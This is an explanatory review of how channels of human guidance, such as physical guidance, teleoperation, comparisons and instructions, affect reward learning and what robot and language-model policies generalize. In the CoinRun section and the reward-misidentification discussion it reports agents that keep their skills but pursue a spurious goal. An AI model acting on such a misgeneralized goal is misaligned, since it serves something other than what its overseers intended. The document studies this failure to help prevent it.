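# How the channel of human guidance shapes what a learned policy generalizes

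## Guidance channels and the ways a learner can misread them

People teach robots and language models in several ways. A person can move a robot's arm through a task by hand, drive the arm with a controller, film their own hands at work, describe what they want in words, or pick the better of two attempts. Each of these is a guidance channel, a means of conveying a person's intention to the learner. "Intention" covers what the person wants done in every situation, including those absent from the training data. The learner ends up with a policy, a rule that turns what a system observes (camera images, joint angles, a written question) into what it does.

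Robotics and language modelling rely on different channels. Robot builders have collected most of their large datasets by remote control, largely because the devices are cheap and easy to get. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts how comparisons between answers became widely known through ChatGPT. Cost and convenience explain much of this difference. It is harder to test whether the choice of channel also affects what a learner infers the person wants.

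### Five ways to teach one task

Suppose two boxes stand on a table and a robot arm should pick up the larger one.

In physical guidance, also called kinesthetic teaching, the teacher moves the arm by hand to the larger box and closes the gripper. The system records the joint positions, the gripper's path, and when it opens and closes, according to Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*. The teacher has precise control and can feel where a joint reaches its limit. But the arm is passive, so the recording contains no motor commands. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recovered the commands by resetting the scene and sending the arm along the recorded path. They used the difference between the recorded pose and the arm's current pose as the command at each moment. Replay also gives camera images without the teacher's hand in them. Replay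 works well in free space but badly where the gripper has to press on something, because recorded positions don't include force. Adding a force sensor doesn't easily solve this, because the sensor also picks up the teacher's pushing. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) treats such readings as unusable for learning.

In teleoperation, the teacher drives the arm through a device, such as a virtual-reality controller whose movements the gripper follows, or a spacemouse, which works like a joystick. The system records the teacher's commands directly, but the teacher loses the feel of the arm and some skill in moving it. Ye and colleagues list the problems as delay, uncertainty about how far a hand movement will carry the robot, and lower precision. If the teacher overshoots the box and comes back, the recording includes the overshoot.

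With video, the teacher picks up the box with their own hand in front of a camera. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) explains that such footage records the motion of hand and object at close range, the order of the steps, and the changes in the objects. It contains no robot commands, and images alone cannot fully determine the forces. The body and viewpoint also differ from the robot's. Training a robot on this footage therefore requires reconstructing actions that the robot could perform. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that distinct hand motions can map to the same robot command, while other motions have no feasible robot version.

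With verbal guidance, the teacher says "pick up the larger box". This is the only one of the five records that explicitly includes the feature that matters. It omits almost everything about the movement (where to grip, how fast, how hard), and "larger" could still mean taller or bulkier.

To make a comparison, the teacher watches two clips, one of the arm lifting the large box and one of it lifting the small box, and marks the first as better. The record contains only the clips and that mark, not the teacher's reason or how much better the first clip was. Both attempts may have been clumsy. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used comparisons to replace the reward that a simulated environment would normally supply, and its raters didn't need to understand the algorithm. Ratings are similar, except that the teacher scores a single clip, say from 1 to 10.

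### From a record to a policy

Physical guidance and teleoperation produce demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the desired behaviour. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to propose actions close to the teacher's in each recorded situation. With a language model, the demonstration is a written answer and the "action" is the next piece of text. The training rewards only resemblance to the teacher, without reference to size or success.

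A comparison contains no action to copy, so engineers first fit a reward model, a function that scores any behaviour. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries things, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. (Reward can also come from a fixed rule, such as the points in a video game.) Lambert writes that for language models, training on example answers adjusts the model piece by piece towards a particular text, while reinforcement learning works on the whole response and pushes towards whatever scores better.

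The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If behaviour $A$ has score $r(A)$ and $B$ has score $r(B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores counts. With a gap of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 0.73: the person picks the better option 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the collected judgements were most probable. (Some versions multiply the gap by a rationality coefficient, to allow for more or less reliable judges.)

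### Bias, noise and ambiguity

Three different things can go wrong between intention and policy, and they call for different remedies.

Bias is a systematic distortion by the channel. Li and colleagues describe a recorded situation and action $(s, a)$ as coming from $\phi_x(\pi_H(s), \rho)$, where $\pi_H$ is what the person would do, $\rho$ is the physics of the scene, and $\phi_x$ is the effect of channel $x$. Their example is a joystick, which makes straight lines easy, so straight lines appear in the data whether or not the person cares about them. Comparisons can also be biased. If the camera sits low and close to one box, that box looks bigger, and honest raters will keep favouring it. Collecting more data in the same way repeats the distortion.

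Noise is random error, such as a slip of the thumb or a careless click, and it averages out over many choices. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for it by assigning a 27% chance to the person picking the worse option when the two options' scores differ by 1.

Ambiguity means several intentions fit the same data, even if the data are flawless. Suppose the learner is meant to take the large box, and in every training session the large box was red and the small one blue. Colour is then a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right behaviour in training without being the reason for it. "Take the large box" and "take the red box" require the same movement in every recorded scene, so the data provide no basis for behavioural cloning to select one over the other.

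The same holds for comparisons, and the formula shows exactly how. Let a clip's score be $w_{size}$ if the arm takes the large box plus $w_{colour}$ if it takes the red one. In training, the gap between the two clips is always $w_{size} + w_{colour}$. If that sum is 1, every row below predicts the training judgements equally well:

| $w_{size}$, $w_{colour}$ | Training pair: preference for large red over small blue | New pair: preference for large blue over small red |
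|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 73% | 27% |

After 100 comparisons, the observed share will typically be within about 4 percentage points of the true 73%, and after 10,000, within about half a point. More comparisons therefore give a very precise estimate of the sum of the weights but no information about how that sum is split between them.

When a large blue box is compared with a small red one, the large box has a 73% chance of being preferred if size matters and a 27% chance if colour does. Each judgement for the large box therefore multiplies the odds for size over colour by about 2.7, and each judgement for the small box divides them by the same amount. Ten judgements that split seven to three for the large box multiply the odds for size by about 55, whereas even ten thousand comparisons would not separate the two explanations if both predicted the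 same judgements.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes this structure in general form. The true reward depends on one feature, but a second feature is highly correlated with it in the training data, so the fitted model may attribute the reward to the second. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, an agent should fetch a key, and most of the keys in training are yellow.

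### An agent that learned to run right

The best-known demonstration of the effects of ambiguity involved no human teacher. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

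This is misgeneralization, meaning competent behaviour in new conditions that serves something other than the intended goal. An agent that falls into the first pit lacks the skill, whereas the CoinRun agents kept the skill and used it for the wrong goal. Their reward was correct, given only for reaching the coin, without bias or noise. But during training "reach the coin" and "run right" produced the same reward, so which of the two the agent picked up depended on the learner. In a maze variant, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so those agents, at least, would probably have taken the red box.

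These were small networks that learned arcade games from scratch, and the result is now several years old, but it remains useful as a clear example. Later work has added two practical points, the first of which concerns measurement. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected a displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script of random rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%. A success rate therefore means little without the rate that a policy ignoring the intended goal would reach by accident.

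The other is how much variety training needs to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary training in three maze games. Two needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goal from the cue, and the third about 1%. They also proved that a few such levels may not suffice. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of levels distinguishes the goal from the cue, a policy that follows the cue everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that stops within $\alpha$ of the optimal return can end with that policy. A neural network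 trained to be nearly right on average may therefore need many blue large boxes, even though an ideal statistician would need only a handful.

When a reward model is fitted to human comparisons, it can learn to reward a misleading cue, and the policy then optimizes the wrong reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the policy learned the wrong behaviour. The two failures look alike, but scoring the bad behaviour with the reward model tells them apart. A high score points to a fault in the reward model, and a low score to one in the policy.

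### Changing only the channel

To test whether the guidance channel changes what a policy generalizes, an experiment should vary only the channel and keep the task, the learner and the amount of data fixed. It must then use cue-conflict tests, in which the intended feature and a spurious cue call for different behaviour. For example, a policy trained on large red boxes could be tested with a large blue box beside a small red one. Success on more large red boxes would not show whether the policy had learned to respond to size or colour.

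Changing the guidance channel could plausibly change what a policy generalizes, because a new channel brings new biases and its guidance may fit a different set of intentions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves, for one class of reward functions, that comparisons ranging over all possible behaviours leave strictly less ambiguity about the intended reward than demonstrations do. Real comparisons cover only recorded clips, though, and if every large box in those clips is red, that advantage doesn't help the learner tell colour from size.

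In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They used 10,000 items of each type and a common training setup in ten simulated environments. No type performed best in every environment, and comparisons, the usual default, often did no better than the others. Adding noise made reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drift further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But the teachers were simulated, and a "description" was an average reward attached to a cluster of similar situations rather than a sentence. The tests also measured performance only on the training task, so they don't show what a policy trained with each type of feedback would generalize under changed conditions.

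Matching the amount of data across channels also needs care, because ten thousand comparisons take a person far less effort than ten thousand demonstrations, and each carries less information. Channels that all yield demonstrations are easier to match. Li and colleagues had one person give 100 demonstrations per task by hand, by virtual-reality controller and by spacemouse, switching methods every ten demonstrations, and trained the same kind of policy on each set. They reported a single success rate over 20 trials, half under familiar conditions and half under new ones. That rate doesn't distinguish a robot that fumbles its grip from one that grips well but picks up the wrong box.

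## Working out what each channel can reveal about an intention

Before collecting any data, a designer can estimate how much a learner could infer about a person's intention from a given channel. This depends largely on what else the person could have done. Choosing between two clips rules out only one alternative, while guiding a robot arm across a crowded table rules out every other path the arm could have taken.

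### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general model on this idea. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice that comes close to the best available under the reward the person has in mind. The model has three parts. The choice set $C$ holds the options the person could have picked. A grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into robot behaviour, which is necessary because a sentence or the press of a button has no reward of its own. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. The probability that the person picks option $c$ is then

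$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that people's choices fall short of the best by some average amount. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

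Four common kinds of feedback fit this form as follows:

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clip itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the moving arm | The arm's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
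| Emergency stop | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the full planned path |

An instruction can also be interpreted as a choice among the sentences a person could have said. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. A learner that considers the other available sentences can therefore rule out that intention.

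The choice set also determines which features the feedback can give information about. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the answer can show that they want the robot to avoid the rug, but not whether the goal matters. A demonstration does give information about the goal, because the person could also have chosen paths that never reach it.

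The choice set in a comparison is exactly the two clips the software showed, but with a demonstration the learner has to infer which alternatives the person chose from. That hidden set is why one demonstration can be so informative, but a wrong guess about it can lead to badly wrong conclusions about the person's intention.

### Narrowing down the reward

Suppose a person clears boxes from a table and cares only about moving large ones. The learner counts two features, the number of large boxes moved and the number of red boxes moved, and gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The true weights are (1, 0), but the learner doesn't know that. Three results are possible:

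- A moves three large boxes, one of them red, which makes (3, 1).
- B moves one large box and two red ones, or (1, 2).
- C moves two large boxes, neither of them red, or (2, 0).

If the person never makes a mistake, each rejected option gives the learner an inequality. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities so far make up the feasible reward region. Only the direction of $(w_1, w_2)$ matters, because doubling both weights leaves every preference unchanged.

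A comparison in which the person prefers A to B gives $3w_1 + w_2 \ge w_1 + 2w_2$, or $2w_1 \ge w_2$. Half of all directions satisfy this inequality, including the true weights but also (−1, −3), under which it is best to leave every box where it is.

Now suppose the person demonstrates A when B and C were also possible. The learner gets the first inequality and a second, $3w_1 + w_2 \ge 2w_1$, or $w_1 + w_2 \ge 0$. Together they leave a wedge of about 108 degrees, or 30% of all directions. This rules out the weights that penalize moving boxes. But (1, 1.5) is still feasible, and under those weights a red box is worth more than a large one.

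One more comparison, between a large blue box and a small red one, would give $w_1 \ge w_2$. This would shrink the region only from 30% to 25%, but would remove every set of weights in which colour counts for more than size. So the size of the region is an imperfect guide to how well a learner will perform when a spurious cue changes.

### Getting the options wrong

A fourth large box was on the table, just out of the person's reach. Moving it as well would have given D, or (4, 1). If the learner wrongly assumes that D was available, it takes the choice of A as evidence that $3w_1 + w_2 \ge 4w_1 + w_2$, or $w_1 \le 0$. Only the weights (0, 0) satisfy all three inequalities.

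A learner that allows for mistakes avoids the contradiction but learns much less. At $\beta = 1$, choosing A from the true set is 2.7 times as probable if only size matters as if only colour matters. Adding D lowers the ratio to 1.2. The result is worse if the learner assumes that A and D were the only options, because the sole inequality is then $w_1 \le 0$ and the learner concludes that the person dislikes moving large boxes.

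Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) named this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper, fuller bag is also on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

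One set of simulations tested which errors do the most harm by giving a simulated person and a learner different choice sets in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. Regret was the reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the person's true choice set. Each type of error had 24 cases, and the median regret was zero for every type, so most errors didn't change what the learner did. When the person had the best option available, mean regret stayed within 0.04 of zero.

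Problems arose when the learner's assumed set of options included a better one that the person never had. Mean regret was 0.23 if the set also contained all the person's real options, but 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, if it left some of them out. When real options were missing, the person's choice could be the worst option in the assumed set, as A is when the learner considers only A and D.

Ordinary habits can cause such errors. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end. The best of those paths was long and crossed some lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted.

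Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because that makes the worst kind of error less likely. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) instead recommends a small one. Its method starts with the person's own demonstrations and adds only alternatives that the person could confidently have produced, such as those that result from small changes to their teleoperation input.

The two recommendations suit different situations. If the assumed set leaves out a real option, the learner loses an inequality but never gains a false one, as long as the person picked the best option they had. A small set is therefore safer when recordings show what the teacher can do with the device. When nobody knows the teacher's limits, a large set at least includes the poorer alternatives that keep the learner from concluding the opposite of the truth. In either case, a demonstration outside the assumed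 set is a clear sign that the set is wrong.

### A few queries or unlimited feedback

Even with the right choice set, the ranking of channels depends on how much feedback the learner gets. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian, Lin, Wu and Brown, compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by the share of possible weights that each leaves feasible. (A correction here is simply a better path that the person prefers to the robot's own.)

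The first experiment used a small grid with two kinds of cell, drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each type, and repeated this 100 times. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections, and stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge because the person chose one move over all the others at every cell along the path. Each demonstration therefore yields many inequalities, while a query of any other type yields one.

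With unlimited feedback, comparisons win. Larian and colleagues prove that their advantage over demonstrations extends to corrections and stops. Comparisons can set any path against any other, including two bad paths or two that start in different places. The other types have built-in limits:

- Demonstrations show that the best path beats the alternatives from the same start, but they never show which of two bad paths is worse.
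- A correction always starts from the same place as the path it improves.
- A stop sets a path against a shortened version of itself, so it gives information only about features found along that path.

The proof is short because every inequality that the other types can produce is a comparison. The full set of comparisons therefore contains all of these inequalities and, except in degenerate environments, others as well.

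That result concerns the limit, which the experiment never reached. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every query budget tested, though comparisons came close at 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off early because new queries kept cutting the region in much the same direction. If the teacher is reliable, the ranking at small budgets is the relevant one for someone who can collect only a few examples.

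### Why one environment may not be enough

Some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the person gives. If every large box is red and every small one blue, any two results differ by a multiple of (1, 1), so error-free feedback can reveal only the sign of $w_1 + w_2$, which leaves half of all directions of $(w_1, w_2)$ feasible.

The general theorem in Larian and colleagues covers any two environments with the same features and true reward. If the second allows a difference in features that no combination of differences in the first can produce, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. This applies to every channel, which helps explain why learned rewards can fail despite many comparisons. A second table with a large blue box and a small red one would supply the missing difference.

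The layout also had a strong effect in practice. Across 200 randomly drawn grids of six cells, the best possible demonstrations sometimes narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge and sometimes left a large region. Grids dominated by one kind of cell tended to leave more ambiguity because their best paths had similar features.

The researchers therefore designed a teaching algorithm that first chooses environments, repeatedly adding the one that offers the most new inequalities, and then picks the most useful feedback within them. They compared it with a teacher that spread the same number of queries at random. They used two simulated domains with 50 layouts each, held out ten layouts per domain for testing, and ran the comparison ten times. This time, regret meant the reward lost compared with the best possible policy.

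In the simpler domain, the algorithm reduced regret on the held-out layouts to zero with all four types of feedback, while random teaching left clearly higher regret with each. In the second domain, where an agent must reach a goal without touching lava, the algorithm reduced regret to near zero, and random teaching again did worse. The number of environments the algorithm needed depended on the type of feedback, averaging 4.9 across the two domains with demonstrations, 6.9 with comparisons or corrections, and 8.9 with emergency stops.

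Under random teaching in the lava domain, emergency stops did better than comparisons, even though they came last on the general measure. Touching lava had a weight of −8, far larger than any other feature's, and the stops came mostly just before the agent entered it. Two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so comparisons often gave no information about that weight. A generally weak channel can therefore be the better choice if it draws feedback at the critical moment. Stops were still less dependable overall. Across all 50 lava layouts under the selective algorithm, they left a mean regret of 0.188, while the other three feedback types left none.

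These results rest on strong assumptions. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner already knows, and the teacher never makes a mistake. The selective teacher also knows the true weights and how every training environment works. No people took part. Assuming known features is especially unrealistic for a robot that learns from camera images, where the spurious cue might be a shadow or the edge of the table that nobody thought to list as a feature.

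### Simulated feedback without a list of features

Metz and colleagues compared six feedback types in simulation. They dropped the assumption that the features are known and trained neural networks as reward models. The behaviour segments, up to 50 steps long, came from agents at various stages of training, so they included both clumsy and skilled ones.

The simulation calculated ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward. For demonstrations and corrections, a trained expert agent took over from the same starting point. The reward model then learned to score a demonstration above random behaviour, and a correction above the segment it improved on.

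This difference showed up in the learned rewards. In the six environments with simulated bodies that run, walk or swim, rewards learned from most feedback types correlated closely with the true reward on fresh data. Those learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less closely. The researchers attribute this to the experts, whose behaviour reflects the true reward only indirectly. Some of the gap therefore comes from the simulation's design, and a study with human teachers might find a different gap.

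Noise hurt the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from descriptions or demonstrations, although the demonstration rewards started with a lower correlation. The trained agents often performed well even when their reward models had become much less accurate, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that noise mostly flipped judgements between nearly equal segments, which pushed the model to rely on clearer differences.

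A reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the trained agent would do. Some agents controlling a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance even though their reward models correlated less well with the true reward than those in other environments. Agents controlling a four-legged "ant" fell short despite a high correlation. So a good score on held-out clips doesn't guarantee a good policy. A good policy on the training task also doesn't prove that the reward model captured the intention, since a reward that merely favours expert-like movement may be enough for that task.

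Averaging the scores from all six types matched the best single type in the HalfCheetah running task, but in the Walker2d walking task it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the models that were more certain didn't reliably fix this. In earlier trials on the running task, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that setting, and including them tended to make the combination worse.

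### Setting the rationality coefficient

Combining channels also requires deciding how much to trust each one. Many systems leave $\beta$ at 1 for every channel, which treats them all as equally dependable. But a person who can reliably say which of two clips is better may be very bad at using a joystick.

Suppose a teacher wants the large blue box but struggles so much with the controls that the right $\beta$ for their demonstrations is 0.1. If each demonstration is modelled as a choice between two boxes, with a gap of 1 in reward, the teacher will end up at the small red box about 48% of the time. If that happens three times in a row, a learner that uses the right $\beta$ multiplies the odds that the teacher cares about colour by $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ multiplies them by $e^{3}$, or about 20, because it treats the teacher's errors with the controls as strong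 evidence of a preference.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect in simulated grids with coloured tiles. Before teaching the real task, each simulated person gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards, and the researchers used this feedback to estimate $\beta$. When the feedback was very noisy, learners that used the estimate behaved much better than learners that assumed $\beta = 1$, and almost as well as learners given the true value.

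Overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it, because the probability that the model assigns to a mistake shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ rises. If an option is worse by 1, the model gives it a probability of at most 0.37 at $\beta = 1$ and at most 0.007 at $\beta = 5$. If the person makes one such mistake, a learner that overestimates $\beta$ will almost rule out the true reward. Underestimating $\beta$ made the learner more cautious and its estimated weights less accurate, but its behaviour was only slightly worse. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

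The right value of $\beta$ also affects which channel a learner should use. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at the start, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Their test treated every answer as correct, as did the five-query experiment by Larian and colleagues. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people were very noisy, comparisons were more informative from the start, even with the same $\beta$ for both channels. A careless person choosing among many possible demonstrations will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit them to two options that differ in a useful way.

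If the learner picks its own queries, a wrong $\beta$ can affect both what it asks and how it interprets the answer. In one simulation, the true values of $\beta$ were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. Using the correct values to choose queries made a particularly large difference because a default of 1 overstated the reliability of demonstrations and understated that of comparisons. In another simulation, where the default was too high for every channel and demonstrations were the most reliable, the correct values mattered a great deal for interpreting the answers.

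A study with seven people gave similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the two channels.

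Fitting $\beta$ can partly compensate for some biases as well as for random error. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly drawn to intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$ and 0.11 with a fitted one, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. A learner with a perfect model of the bias reached 0.05. But fitting did not help with people who were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out. No single level of randomness could describe the pattern of their errors, and the best-fitting $\beta$ changed from one reward to the next.

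Calibration also requires people to pursue a reward that the researchers already know, such as "cross the red tiles and avoid the blue ones", the way they would pursue their own aims. This is easy to arrange on a coloured grid but may be much harder for a household robot, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate $\beta$ in that setting.

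## Choosing between guiding a robot by hand and teleoperating it

A rationality coefficient represents a teacher's trouble with the controls as random error. But devices also change a teacher's movements in consistent ways, and behavioural cloning copies those changes. Physical guidance and teleoperation are easy to compare on this point because both yield demonstrations.

Li and colleagues call the source of this distortion the channel modifier, written $\phi_x$ in their formula for recorded data. If the teacher wants the arm to reach the larger of two boxes, a clumsy device may bend the path or jerk the wrist, but the arm will normally still get there. A device can therefore distort the movement while leaving the evidence about the goal intact. Most research on these devices concerns the movement.

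### Recording a demonstration

Physical guidance takes two passes. In the first, the controller cancels the arm's weight so the teacher can move it freely. In the second, the robot replays the recorded path to recover the commands and capture clean camera images.

Teleoperation needs only one pass, because the computer logs commands and images while the robot moves. With the virtual-reality (VR) controller, the gripper follows the teacher's hand while the teacher holds down a button. The teacher can release the button to bring the hand back to a comfortable position. With a spacemouse, the teacher instead sets the gripper's direction and speed.

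Clean images are also possible without replay. In *KineDex*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) strapped a robot hand to the teacher's hand, filmed the lesson as it happened, and used software to paint the teacher out of the images. Their policies succeeded in 74.4% of trials across nine tasks, including plugging in a charger and squeezing toothpaste. When they left the teacher in the training images, the policies failed all 180 trials. The researchers attribute the failures to the mismatch between training images with a person in them and trial images without one. A policy that had learned to follow the teacher's hand, a spurious cue, would also have failed in this way.

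### How replay loses contact force

The arms in these studies behave roughly like springs. The controller pulls the gripper towards a target with a force proportional to the remaining distance:

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x).$$

Suppose a teacher presses the robot's finger against a table. The finger stays at the surface whether the push is gentle or hard, so the log contains the same position for both. When the controller later uses that position as its target, the finger reaches the target just as it touches the table, and the controller's force drops to zero.

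Pressing something that gives way, such as the pump on a bottle, causes a similar problem. If the pump resists with 16 newtons and the stiffness $k$ is 800 newtons per metre, the arm stops 2 centimetres short of the position the teacher reached. To push the pump all the way down, the target would have to lie 2 centimetres below that position. A teleoperator sets such a target without thinking, by moving the controller further until the pump goes down.

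Li and colleagues had this problem when they taught a robot to press a hand-sanitizer pump. They had no force sensor. When a replay failed, they ran it again and added a correction based on how far the arm had fallen short the first time. The robot then dispensed the sanitizer, but the extra pass doubled the replay time and made the commands very jerky.

Measuring the force works better. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, put sensors at the base of a robot hand's fingertips and had teachers hold the fingers above them. The sensors therefore measured the contact with the object but not the teacher's grip. The researchers then moved each target further into the object in proportion to the measured force $f$:

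$$x_{\text{target}} = x_{\text{recorded}} + k_f f.$$

Policies trained on these targets succeeded in an average of 76% of trials across six tasks, with 30 trials per task. Policies trained on the recorded positions almost never succeeded. Both kinds of policy received the force readings as input, so the difference came from the commands they had learned to copy. In the nut-unscrewing task, the position-trained policy loosened the nut in 23 of 30 trials by pushing on its corners, but never grasped it to finish the task. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with their robot hand, where switching off force control cut average success from 74.4% to 16.7%.

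A robot that reaches the right place and then barely touches the object probably has this problem. A designer can catch it before training by replaying a few demonstrations and checking whether the robot completes the task.

### Consistent actions and varied states

Even when replay works, two datasets of the same size can differ in how easy they are to learn from. Li and colleagues measured two properties. Action consistency means that the teacher gives similar commands in similar situations. To measure its opposite, action variance, they took each recorded command $a$, found the $K$ recorded situations most like its own, and compared it with the average command $\bar a_K$ in those situations:

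$$\text{action variance} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} (a - \bar a_K)^2.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of recorded moments. If every command near a certain position is "2 centimetres left", the variance there is zero. If half are "2 centimetres left" and half "2 centimetres right", the average is no movement and the variance is 4 square centimetres. State diversity is the spread of the situations themselves, and the researchers estimated it in the same way. State diversity helps because a policy that drifts off course needs examples of what to do from there.

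Physical guidance gave more consistent commands on the two tasks that needed little force, opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down. Teleoperation covered a wider range of positions. On the sanitizer task, the forced second replay made the physically guided data inconsistent as well as jerky.

Both measures use only the position of the arm. They would give the same scores to a dataset in which every large box is red and one in which the colours vary, as long as the arm moved the same way in both. A dataset can therefore score well on both measures and still contain a perfect spurious cue.

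### The policies that Li and colleagues trained

The study's single demonstrator had used none of the devices before and practised equally with each. The researchers trained diffusion policies, networks that refine random movements step by step into a short sequence of commands. They chose the best of each policy's last five saved versions by testing them under familiar conditions, which does not favour a version that generalizes. They then ran the chosen version through 20 final trials, half of which were out of distribution, meaning in conditions that differ from those of the training data.

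Physical guidance produced the best policies for the drawer, by a large margin, and for the glass, but it did worse than teleoperation on the sanitizer pump. These results fit the data measurements, but with one teacher they could also depend on that person's skills.

Twelve computer science and engineering students also tried all three devices. They needed less practice to feel confident with physical guidance (p = 0.038), and rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than teleoperation, though more tiring. Most preferred physical guidance for completing a particular task but teleoperation for collecting data on a large scale.

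Their ratings of physical guidance followed the same pattern on the sanitizer task, where that method had led to poor policies. A teacher can feel the pump go down but can't tell that the recording is missing the force of the push. So when a task involves force, a teacher's confidence doesn't reliably indicate data quality.

### The mark each device leaves on the motion

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, May 2026) compared physically guiding a robot with teleoperating it by joystick or by hand gestures that a sensor tracked. Eight people taught the robot to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. With two or three layouts per task, this gave 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times in the layout the teacher had used. The table gives the share of successful replays and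 the average length of a demonstration.

| Channel | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical guidance | 88.0%, 17.4 s | 83.0%, 19.5 s | 58.1%, 24.0 s |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26.1 s | 80.3%, 39.2 s | 53.1%, 65.3 s |
| Hand gestures | 92.7%, 38.2 s | 72.2%, 41.6 s | 48.8%, 74.8 s |

Vanc and colleagues trained no policies, so these figures measure replay, not generalization. The success rates also come from fewer independent cases than the number of replays suggests. Each channel had only 16 cable demonstrations, so one demonstration accounts for about 6 percentage points, more than the gap between physical guidance and the joystick. The differences in time are much clearer.

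The recorded paths also differed. Joystick users had to split a movement into separate shifts and turns, so their paths came out in segments. Gesture paths were noisy where people tried to turn the gripper precisely, partly because the sensor lost track of the hand. With physical guidance, a teacher who focuses only on the gripper can leave the rest of the arm in a position that makes the next step awkward.

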